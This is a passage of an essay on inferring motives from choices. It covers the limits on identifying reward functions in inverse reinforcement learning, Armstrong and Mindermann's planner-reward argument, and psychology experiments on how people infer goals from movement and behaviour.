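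The reply answers the proof, which concerns a poor description of the states rather than rewards in general. But it concedes the larger point, which is close to Winch's about voting, because an observer who knows nothing of promises or turn-taking may never think to record which café the woman visited yesterday. Even if the states include this, a reward for going wherever she did not go yesterday fits a woman who likes variety as well as one who is keeping her word.

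Another reply is to assign a heavy penalty to forbidden acts. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shop selling a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the customer. Anyone caught stealing loses 100. If the chance of getting caught is one in two, stealing is worth 60 − 50 = 10 and buying is worth 30, so an honest customer and a prudent one both pay. In a shop with no guard, only the honest customer would pay, and a program with data on that choice could give her an extra penalty for stealing. This would predict her behavior well, but with any finite penalty, the program would predict that she steals if the trinket is valuable enough, and she may not think of stealing as something a large enough gain could justify. Arnold and colleagues prefer to write norms down separately, in a logical language, and let the program maximize reward only among the acts that best comply with them. Bossert and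 Suzumura treat the dinner guest's manners in much the same way, and their difficulty about what may go on the list applies here too.

### Values that nobody has shown

Another criticism is that even a program that interprets every observed choice correctly can miss preferences, because people care about many things they have never had occasion to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Statistics about other people can fill some gaps, as when a music service guesses which new band a listener will like, but they don't help with unprecedented events or with wants that depend on someone's particular circumstances.

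De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values as well as from actions. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things that almost everyone values, such as health. On his account, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose that catching flu has a value of −100 for Miriam, and she believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Even if the vaccination is worth nothing to her in itself, it has a value of 15 because it reduces her expected loss from 20 to 5.

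A program given only the fact that Miriam gets vaccinated may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx argues that this gets her psychology wrong and prevents the program from inferring that she wants to avoid flu. The program would also wrongly predict that she would still get vaccinated if she learned she was already immune.

This problem comes more from careless use of the decision process than from the process itself. The formalism distinguishes the reward for a state from the value of reaching it. If the states include having flu and the transitions include the vaccine's effect, a program can assign the reward to staying well, and de Font-Reaulx agrees that existing tools could represent this. The program would still need evidence to choose between the two explanations, such as what Miriam does when she hears that she is immune. It would also have to assume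 that she acts fairly consistently on what she wants, since many people want to stay well but never get round to being vaccinated.

Where this can be done, it improves predictions and also gives an observer part of the point of an action, because "she wants to avoid flu" is an answer she could give to "Why?". But such answers run out. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. A program could assign pain a large negative number and predict the exercise, the vaccination and the visits to the dentist, but the number would not explain to someone who had never been in pain why anybody minds it.

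## Proofs of what choices leave undetermined

An observer who has watched Ana for ten mornings is uncertain about her motives partly because the record is short. Computer scientists and economists have also worked out what the observer could infer from an unlimited record, which would give the exact probability that Ana takes each option in each situation. They call a reward function identifiable if it is the only one that fits such a record. Strictly speaking, no reward function is identifiable, though some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

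### Reward functions that lead to the same choices

Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which behaviour is best, just as giving a mountain's height in feet instead of metres doesn't change the height. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They distinguish it from experimental unidentifiability, which arises when we have seen an agent in too few environments.

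Andrew Ng and colleagues described a less obvious change in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which researchers call potential shaping. Give each state s any number you like, its potential Φ(s). Then replace the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the formula adds when someone arrives in a state, it takes away again when they leave. Over a whole route everything cancels except the potential of the starting point, so all routes from that point gain or lose the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

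Suppose again that walking on has a reward of −1 for Ana and that drinking the farther café's coffee, one step later, has a reward of 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, walking on has a value of 8, against 6.3 for the near café. Now give being in the farther café a potential of 10, and every other state a potential of 0. Walking there now has a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and drinking the coffee has a reward of 10 − 10 = 0. The total is still 8, so Ana does the same thing under both reward functions. Under the original one, she puts up with the walk for the sake of the coffee. Under the new one, she loves arriving and gets nothing from the coffee, although leaving without it would have a reward of −10.

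Assuming that the agent is noisily rational doesn't remove this ambiguity. Shaping changes the value of every option in a state by the same amount, so the probability of choosing each one stays the same. Kang explains that this is the only ambiguity left once we know how consistently the agent chooses. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows why by counting. If there are n states with k options in each, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The choice probabilities supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because they must add up to 1 in each state. This leaves one number per state undetermined.

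Economists often deal with this by fixing the reward for one action in every state before they start. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, for instance, the specification includes the cost of replacing an engine, and economists infer only the rest from the data.

### Watching someone in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues note that a reward function that reproduces people's current behaviour may not predict what they will do after their circumstances change. They prove that observing an agent's choices in two settings is typically enough to determine the rewards, apart from an added constant. The rewards must be the same in both settings, and the settings must differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily the agent discounts the future.

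Suppose a program assigns Ana a reward of 8 for walking on and nothing for the coffee. Then the farther café closes for a week of repairs, and she knows it. If she had been walking on for the coffee, doing so now has a value of −1, so she goes into the near café. If the program is right, she still walks past it. Going into the near café that week would therefore show that the program was wrong.

If the 8 is a reward for *arriving* at the farther café, as in the shaping formula, a walk to a locked door no longer earns it, so a locked door can't distinguish this account from the original one. To tell them apart, we would have to see what Ana does when she becomes less patient. At a discount factor of 0.1, walking on for the coffee has a value of 0, compared with 0.7 for the near café, but walking on for the pleasure of arriving still has a value of 8.

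Amin and Singh consider an observer who can place the agent in any environment. The number of environments the observer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so a problem with a million states requires at most about twice as many environments as one with a thousand. Nobody can rearrange Ana's life like this, but an observer who waits until the colleague is on holiday uses the same method.

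*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity is harmless if every compatible reward function leads to the same result for the intended use. For example, a program can choose Ana's route in her present surroundings without determining whether she enjoys arriving or drinking the coffee.

Predictions are riskier in new surroundings. Suppose the farther café is unexpectedly shut one morning in ten. We could add 1 to Ana's reward for finding it open and subtract 9 for finding it shut without changing the average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. No record of her choices could reveal the difference. But if the café starts to close two mornings in ten, the altered rewards lower the value of walking there by an average of 1, in addition to the loss from missing coffee more often. An observer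 who had inferred the altered rewards would expect her to give up on the café sooner than she would. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost anything about the new behaviour wherever the chances change.

### Planners and rewards

All these results assume we know how the agent gets from wants to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. People procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks in systematic ways, so an observer has to infer how well someone plans as well as what they want.

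The planner, p, contains all of a person's rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely. She can say what the person would do in every situation, even ones that never come up, so she would learn nothing from watching further.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner gives p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function. The theorem's other claim, that any planner able to produce π does so for some reward function, is true by definition. So a person's behaviour places no restriction on what they want, and very little on how they plan.

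In a simplified version of the example, Ana walks past the near café whenever her colleague is there and goes in whenever he is away. Each row of the table describes a planner and a reward function that together produce exactly this policy.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid her colleague and, if he is away, to have a short walk | She takes the best option |
| Nothing at all | She follows the rule "walk on if he is there, go in if he isn't" |
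| To do whatever that rule prescribes | She takes the option with the most immediate reward |
| Not to do what that rule prescribes | She takes the option with the least immediate reward |
| To meet her colleague and, if he is away, to have a long walk | She takes the worst option by her own lights |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle accounts degenerate. The last account is the first with both the planner and the rewards negated. In it, when her colleague is in the near café, Ana wants to go in and reliably does the opposite.

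These accounts would matter a great deal to a program that acted on Ana's behalf. The program's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done, measured by what she really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the program does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Since every reward function is compatible with Ana's behaviour, the program can't rule that one out.

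Suppose the program picks one of two cafés for Ana, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to pick a café worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. A program that always picks the same café risks this mistake. If it tosses a coin instead, it gets 0 on average in the same case, a regret of 1. No other strategy has a better worst case, so knowing perfectly what Ana does has not helped the program choose for her.

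### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simple theories isn't enough to dismiss a theorem that allows any planner at all. Scientists normally use that preference to discard most of the endless absurd theories that fit any set of data.

They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program containing the shortest planner and reward function that together yield Ana's policy can compute that policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into the account in which she wants nothing and follows a rule. That account is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. The same is true of the other two degenerate accounts, and reversing an account adds only a couple of minus signs. This part of the argument is a proof, but it assumes a reasonable programming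 language, since someone could design one in which the sensible account of Ana is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the sensible account.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that a sensible account of a real person is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to separate how much of each price was due to bias and how much to a liking for chocolate. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from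 mistakes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that simplicity may be enough. The sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because a complicated brain produces complicated behaviour. In that case the degenerate accounts would have to contain the sensible one to compute the policy, so they would be slightly longer. He also thought the argument proved too much, because the same reasoning would seem to make simplicity useless for finding the laws of nature. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe by starting from a void and adding a law specifying that exactly this history will happen.

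Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, whereas his observer can already predict everything and still has to divide the behaviour into wants and mistakes. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, even when we know the whole policy, so the extra information must come from elsewhere. Kokotajlo objected that this doesn't make the sensible account more complex. A program that prints a long string of nines also contains information that isn't in the string, such as how it generates the nines, but it may still be the shortest way to produce the string. Armstrong replied that a sensible account must yield a measure of bias as well as the behaviour, and that nobody has found a simple way to compute the bias from the behaviour.

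Kokotajlo is right that this half of the argument remains a conjecture, but his reply is much weaker against the reversed Ana. In the usual version of the simplicity rule, each additional bit in a description halves its probability. If the reversed account of Ana takes three more bits to describe, the sensible account is eight times as likely, and no later observation can improve those odds, because the two accounts predict the same behaviour. Nobody who knew Ana would think there was one chance in nine that she secretly longed to meet the man she avoids, so people must be relying on something besides simplicity.

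### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share many of these beliefs. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but it is too crude for people who make systematic mistakes. Davidson's principle of charity is another. It rules out the reversed Ana, because she acts against her own wishes every time she buys a coffee.

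Armstrong hopes to find a small set of assumptions that would let a program infer the rest. He suggests that if the program already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. This is probably practical, but it leaves psychologists to decide what people want. When they report that people save too little for old age, they have already decided that the people in their studies want to be comfortable later and are not happy to be poor.

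### Acting without settling on one motive

Some recent work uses the whole set of reward functions compatible with the observed choices. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticize the usual practice of picking one of these functions more or less arbitrarily and treating it as the truth. They recommend the choice whose worst outcome across the set is least bad.

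Suppose a friend is booking a table for Ana on a morning when her colleague is away. If she likes the farther café's coffee, that café is better for her by 1.7, since walking on is worth 8 and the near café 6.3. If she was only avoiding her colleague, the near café is better by 1, because it saves her the walk. Booking the near café risks a loss of 1.7 and booking the farther one a loss of 1, so the friend should book the farther one. Lazzati and Metelli call this worst-case loss of 1 the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose. If it is too large, the friend needs to find out more before booking.

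Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply a similar idea to people who are imperfect in different ways. They start from an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best, and keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. One driver may be good on motorways and poor in towns, and another the reverse, so their records together can exclude reward functions that neither record excludes alone. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining reward functions never grows as they add demonstrators. They also prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to the reward functions that make ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. In some cases they construct, a maximum-entropy method stays wrong by a fixed amount while their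 own set converges.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to both methods. The friend has a short list of motives only because she assumes that Ana chooses fairly sensibly. Without some such assumption, the list would include every reward function, and she could only guess among them. Kim and colleagues' limits exclude the reversed Ana because she falls far short of what she wants, but someone has to choose the limits, and if they are too strict, they exclude the true explanation as well. A reward function that values everything equally satisfies any limit, so the researchers need a further rule to exclude it.

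### Wrong assumptions about options, knowledge and plans

Normative assumptions can also be false. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the relation between what people want and what they do is much more complicated than any of the standard models allow. They calculate how far behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred rewards are wrong. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), no model of human behaviour will ever be free of misspecification.

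A program that is right about how rational a person is can still infer the wrong motive if it is mistaken about what the person can do or knows. If it thinks that a man in a wheelchair could enter a café with three steps at the door, it will conclude that he stays out because he dislikes the place. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone travels to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant may infer that this person wanted a walk. It would then send them on more walks, even though they wanted a drink.

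They also simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last possible one. They designed their first program to treat her as rational apart from random slips. After six days, it gave a probability close to 1 that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally wrote it, the program attributed her whole record to slips, and its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to its starting value. A second program allowed that she might give today's effort far more weight than tomorrow's, as people who procrastinate do. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

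Good predictions may not reveal this sort of error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. One that represents her goal correctly could predict all 100, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal might bring it below 99. If we judge the two programs only by how often they are right, we may choose the one that has her motive wrong.

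Still, this program will fail on the hundredth day, and the man outside the closed café will probably go in if he finds it open. More evidence can expose these errors, but it could never expose one about the reversed Ana.

### What the perfect predictor lacks

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has all the predictive understanding anyone could have, more than the kiosk keeper, who relied on the green van. She also has partial causal understanding, because she knows which changes in Ana's surroundings would make Ana take a different route. But she cannot say what Ana wants, so predicting an action, however well, is not the same as knowing its motive.

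She also doesn't know what process inside Ana produces the walk. A planner is only a function from rewards to policies, and very different mechanisms can compute the same function. Ana might want nothing and follow a rule, in which case she would resemble Block's conversation machine. We would have to look inside her to find out whether this is so.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how much the procedure behind a choice could reveal about its motive. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, judging from the cards, that he will probably lose. Or she may be in love with him and want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, judging from his manner, that he has the tens. In this hand the two motives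 are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

In the example, the steps of the procedure are labeled, including the one for the probability of winning. Brain activity has no labels, so we would first have to establish that some pattern of it represents Alice's chance of winning and not, say, her excitement. Looking inside the brain would therefore still require interpretation, though we would have much more evidence to go on.

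The proofs do not settle whether there is always a fact about which account is true. A causalist can accept every theorem and say that Ana's wish to avoid her colleague either produced her walk or did not, even if her behaviour does not show which. An interpretationist can say that Ana wants whatever the most charitable account attributes to her, so the reversed account is false. Armstrong regards the division into preferences and rationality as an interpretation we choose for a purpose. But the theorems count against the view that behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations are enough to identify a motive, without a view about what it is reasonable to want.

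They also bear on whether an observer can see the point of Ana's walk. If she wants to avoid her colleague, walking on is worth the trouble to her. If she longs to meet him and always does the opposite of what she wants, she gets nothing from the walk that she would recognize as a gain. An observer who knew only her policy could predict every step in both cases without knowing whether the walk had a point for her.

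## Experiments on how people infer motives from movement and choice

Behaviour alone cannot rule out the reversed Ana, so people must bring assumptions to what they see. Psychologists have tried to identify these assumptions, often by showing people simple movements and asking what the moving thing is trying to do.

### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) describes a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They made it by shifting cardboard shapes a little at a time and photographing them. They asked 34 women students to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she too called the large triangle "he" by the end. The others all described the shapes as living things, usually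 people.

Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 students, to treat the shapes as people, and asked about the shapes' characters and motives. The answers were very similar. Thirty-five students called the large triangle aggressive, quarrelsome or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or because the fight frightened it. Half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman.

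The disc's movement into the house could not by itself have shown viewers its motive, because the same movement would suit someone hiding, looking for something or accepting an invitation. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers find the motive in the surrounding events, here the fight outside the door. Similarly, we see a chase when a dog runs behind a rabbit through high grass, but not when a small rabbit runs behind a big one. A third group of 44 students watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child.

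Heider and Simmel stated that they were not studying whether the answers were correct. The answers probably could not have been correct, since the disc was a piece of cardboard with no motives. So when 33 of 36 people agree on a motive, this may show only that they respond to the same cues.

### What infants expect

Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and a method that Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998 uses this to test how they interpret a reach (Feiman, Carey and Cushman, 2015). An experimenter repeatedly reaches for one of two objects, such as a ball rather than a bear, until the infant loses interest. The objects then switch places. Infants look longer if the experimenter now reaches to the old place for the bear than if she reaches to the new place for the ball. They seem to have noticed what she was reaching for, and not just where her hand went.

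As Feiman and colleagues observe, psychologists know much less about the form in which infants represent such a goal. An infant might think the experimenter is trying to get the ball or trying to avoid the bear. Swapping the objects doesn't show which, just as Ana's ten mornings don't show whether her motive is the coffee or the colleague.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that infants can infer the goal of a reach without ever having reached for things themselves. This counts against the idea that infants understand a reach only by mentally replaying one of their own.

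In another experiment, infants repeatedly watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed the small circle either making the same jump or moving straight to the large one. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump. If they had only got used to the jump, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new. They seem to have expected the small circle to take the shortest route to the large one, which was now a straight line.

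Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, first interpreted such results as evidence that infants can take Dennett's intentional stance towards the circle. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, proposed more modestly that an infant makes sense of the jump by connecting it with the obstacle and the contact with the large circle. All three are in the outside world, so the infant need not suppose that the small circle wants or believes anything. The infant needs only what they call the principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action if the action is the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the circumstances.

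Csibra and Gergely use the joke about the chicken crossing the road to distinguish two kinds of explanation. "To get to the other side" mentions only where the chicken ends up, while "It wanted to be on the other side" puts the goal in the chicken's mind. They think children build the second kind out of the first, because the first fails when someone acts on a false belief. Using only the first kind, an infant could make sense of Ana walking past a café that is shut, but not of her walking past an open one that she thinks is shut.

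The researchers admitted they could not rule out that the infants were attributing wishes to the circle. They suggested testing autistic children, who have particular difficulty with tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. If those children still expected efficient movement, that ability would probably be separate from the ability to attribute mental states. Nobody had run this test when they wrote.

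Csibra and Gergely think that even when adults say the chicken *wanted* to be on the other side, which sounds like naming a cause, they check the explanation by asking whether being there would justify crossing. This is close to Dray's view that an explanation shows an action to be the thing to do. But their claim is about how people decide whether to accept an explanation, and Hempel's objection still applies, since a goal that would justify a movement may not be why it happened.

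### Working backwards from a path to a goal

Inverse planning turns the expectation of efficient action into a calculation. An observer begins with a model of how someone would plan a route to each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to work back from the route to the goal:

P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to be heading for A or B. A person heading for A would take the observed path with probability 0.6, and a person heading for B with probability 0.1. The probability that the person is heading for A is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If the observer instead already knows that people go to B four times as often as to A, the probability is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%.

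Psychologists use almost the same mathematics as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with the same kind of decision process. Engineers use it to find out what the traveller wants, but psychologists use it to test whether ordinary observers reach the conclusions that the formula gives.

### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used animated dots to test how people infer goals from movement. They told 16 people that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. In each animation, one dot moved across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, with the letters A, B and C marking the possible goals. A wall rose from the bottom edge, in some versions with a gap the dot could pass through. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be its goal.

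The researchers compared these ratings with three planning models. In all three, the dot usually takes a short route but sometimes strays. In the simplest model, the dot pursues one goal until it reaches it. In the second, it can change its goal on the way. In the third, it can have a subgoal, such as a place to visit first. The researchers also tried a simple motion rule, which uses only the dot's last move and takes whatever the dot moved towards as its goal.

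The trials with a gap in the wall were the most informative. Goal A was in the top right corner and goal B in the bottom right. When the wall was solid, a dot that went over the top could have been heading for either. When there was a gap, going through it would have saved several steps on the way to B, so going over the top suggested A. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B in such cases, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well. The motion rule rated them about equal because it ignores the earlier route. If the dot then stepped towards B, participants switched to B at once. The model with a single fixed goal still favoured A, while the model that allowed the goal to change matched the participants both before and after that step.

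In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole of each path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to the same place up to four times and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. If the alien had made a detour through the same empty square from several starting points, they expected it to do so again. They were more confident if the detour was long, since a long detour is less likely to be an accident.

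The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Goal judged partway | Earlier goal judged afterwards | Prediction of a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

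The motion rule did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, because the dots were usually heading straight for something and every method gave much the same result. The evidence that people think about planning comes mainly from the trials with a gap and from the third experiment. In the gap trials especially, participants must have considered a route that the dot did not take.

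No single model best matched people's judgements in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants adopted whichever idea of a goal best suited the whole set of paths they saw. They calculated how probable each experiment's animations were under each model, and in every experiment the model that made the animations most probable also best matched people's judgements. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it to account for a puzzling pattern in results they already had.

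### Looking for a truck that isn't there

The dots in the maze could see everything, so participants didn't have to work out what the dots believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to the task. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the other parking space, then goes back to the Korean one. Most people infer that he wanted a third truck, the Mexican one, and thought it would be in the other space, even though it never appears.

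A list of the student's purchases would show only that he chose Korean food, but his route suggests that he had hoped to find something else. Similarly, if Ana walked past the near café, looked in the window of the farther one and then went back to buy coffee at the near one, an observer would suspect that she had hoped to find something at the farther café.

The model infers the student's beliefs and desires together. In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs accordingly, and weighs how much he likes each truck against the effort of walking to it. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the hidden space. Across 73 scenarios, the model's output correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the possibility of false belief from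 the model, the correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When they instead made walking effortless, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.10.

A motion rule had a correlation of only 0.62 for desires, but its 0.77 for beliefs almost equalled the full model's. However, Baker and colleagues report that the rule's outputs fell into two clusters and captured little of the variation within them. The rule also needed ten weights fitted to the data. In their second experiment, 176 people saw only the student's route and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model's correlation was 0.91 and the motion rule's was 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. The model that reasons about the student's mind therefore has a clear advantage for desires and for the hidden carts, but the results for beliefs in the first experiment provide little evidence of one.

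### Agents who plan badly

The model assumes that the student can be wrong about the trucks but plans very well apart from random slips. Real people also plan badly, for example when they lock themselves out of their flats. Under a model that allows only random slips, someone who does this either had a very unlikely accident or wanted to be outside.

In 2021 Arwa Alanqary and colleagues built a model in which agents can confuse one goal with a similar one, run out of time to plan, or do something they didn't intend. On two tasks, stacking blocks and collecting gems from behind locked doors, the model matched people's judgements better than models of nearly ideal agents did.

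Allowing for poor planning can change an observer's conclusions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a player uses her only key on the left-hand door, although she would need it later to get the red gem. An ideal planner would do this with probability 0.01 if she wanted the red gem and 0.3 if she wanted the blue one, so the action favours blue by 30 to 1. But if people who want the red gem often fail to look ahead, and use the key this way with probability 0.15, the action favours blue by only 2 to 1. The observer can then see that the player may want the red gem and need help.

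The more kinds of mistake a model allows, the more goals are compatible with the same behaviour, and a model that allowed every kind would have the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The observer therefore has to assume that some mistakes, such as forgetting that a key works only once, are common and that others, such as always doing the opposite of what one wants, are rare.

Other studies give observers more evidence than a path of movement. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, varied whether people in a story wanted, expected or caused an outcome, and asked participants to infer their mental states from their emotional reactions. Participants could infer what the people wanted in every version. If Ana's face fell when she saw that her colleague was away, an observer would have to reconsider why she passes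 the near café. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, model inferences about behaviour that nobody saw, as when we find a chewed pencil and guess that its owner was anxious. Such evidence is closer to what von Wright and D'Oro recommended, which was to learn more about a person than a list of their choices.

### From matching judgements to understanding actions

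These experiments are good evidence that observers rely on the assumptions that others will avoid needless effort, keep the same goal for a while and act on what they can see. But Baker and his colleagues describe their subject as "action understanding", which suggests that the observers were also at least partly right.

A high correlation means that a model agrees with the average observer, but both may be mistaken. In the maze experiments, the researchers drew each path by first choosing which letter the dot was heading for and then whether it would go around the wall or through the gap. On some paths the dot was heading for B but took the long way round. Partway along these paths, participants judged B unlikely and the best model gave it a low probability. When the dot turned towards B, the model inferred a change of goal, although the researchers had drawn the path with B as the goal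 throughout. One could reply that a dot has no goal and that the procedure is only a way of drawing lines, but in that case the participants' judgements could not have been right either.

The third experiment also provides no evidence of predictive understanding, although its task looks like a test of it. Participants predicted an alien's next route, and the researchers compared their predictions with a model's. The alien never took another route, so the predictions could not be checked against what it did.

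The participants also began with a list of possible goals, which someone watching a stranger in the street doesn't have. The inference can depend heavily on which goals are listed. In the earlier calculation, A had a probability of 86%. If the observer had overlooked a third goal, C, which is just as common and would lead to the observed path with probability 0.9, adding it would lower the probability of A to 0.6 / 1.6, or about 38%.

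Baker and colleagues left five of the 2017 study's 78 food-truck scenarios out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved as the student did in them. This makes sense if the aim is to test a model of how people interpret reasonable behaviour. But the figures of 0.91 and 0.78 therefore don't measure how people interpret a student who takes an irrational route, which is where they are most likely to go wrong by assuming rationality.

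Baker (2012) writes in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* that observers perform "explanation by rationalization", attributing whatever mental states make the behaviour look most rational, and that this doesn't require people to actually be rational. The 2017 study suggests when such explanations might be true. Walking to food is an ancient problem that people may solve efficiently, so an observer who expects efficiency will often be right. In other areas, observers may credit people with more rationality than they have. This is plausible, but to test it researchers would need to record what real people were trying to do and compare it with what observers inferred.

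We also can't tell from the match how observers arrive at their answers. They may apply a theory of how people behave, or imagine themselves in the other person's place and consider what they would do. Baker and colleagues say their model is compatible with either. So Stueber, who thinks we need empathy to recognize someone's reasons, and Abel, who thought empathy only supplied hunches, could both accept the results.

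The maze experiments test only a small part of what it takes to understand the point of an action. A participant who infers that an alien is heading for B can see that it went through the gap because that way was shorter, but she has no idea why anyone would want to be at B. She would do better with the student, because she knows what it is to want lunch, but the model doesn't use that knowledge. It would produce the same numbers for a robot choosing among three charging points. Of all these participants, Heider and Simmel's students, who were watching pieces of cardboard, had the most to say about what made the actions worthwhile to those who performed them. They described a bully's rage at being thwarted and a couple's joy at getting away from him.

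## Experiments in which people misjudge motives, including their own

The maze experiments could not test whether observers inferred motives correctly, because the dots had no motives. Some psychologists have come closer by controlling part of what makes a person act, then asking an observer or that person to explain the action.

### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought of Castro. Some students read that the writer was free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had told him which side to take. The students answered on a scale from 10 (firmly against Castro) to 70 (firmly in favour). Their own views of Castro averaged 32. A second experiment, with 97 students, used a speech for a college debate. The table gives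 the average estimates for texts that argued one side.

| Who picked the side | Exam answer for Castro | Exam answer against | Debate speech for Castro | Debate speech against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 60 | 17 | 58 | 23 |
| Someone else | 44 | 23 | 41 | 24 |

When someone else picked the side, the gap between the two kinds of text in the bottom row was about half as large as when the writer chose. There would have been no gap if readers had ignored an assigned side. Readers had noticed the instruction. In the second experiment, those who read a pro-Castro speech written to order rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write a speech on an assigned side themselves, but this made no clear difference to their estimates.

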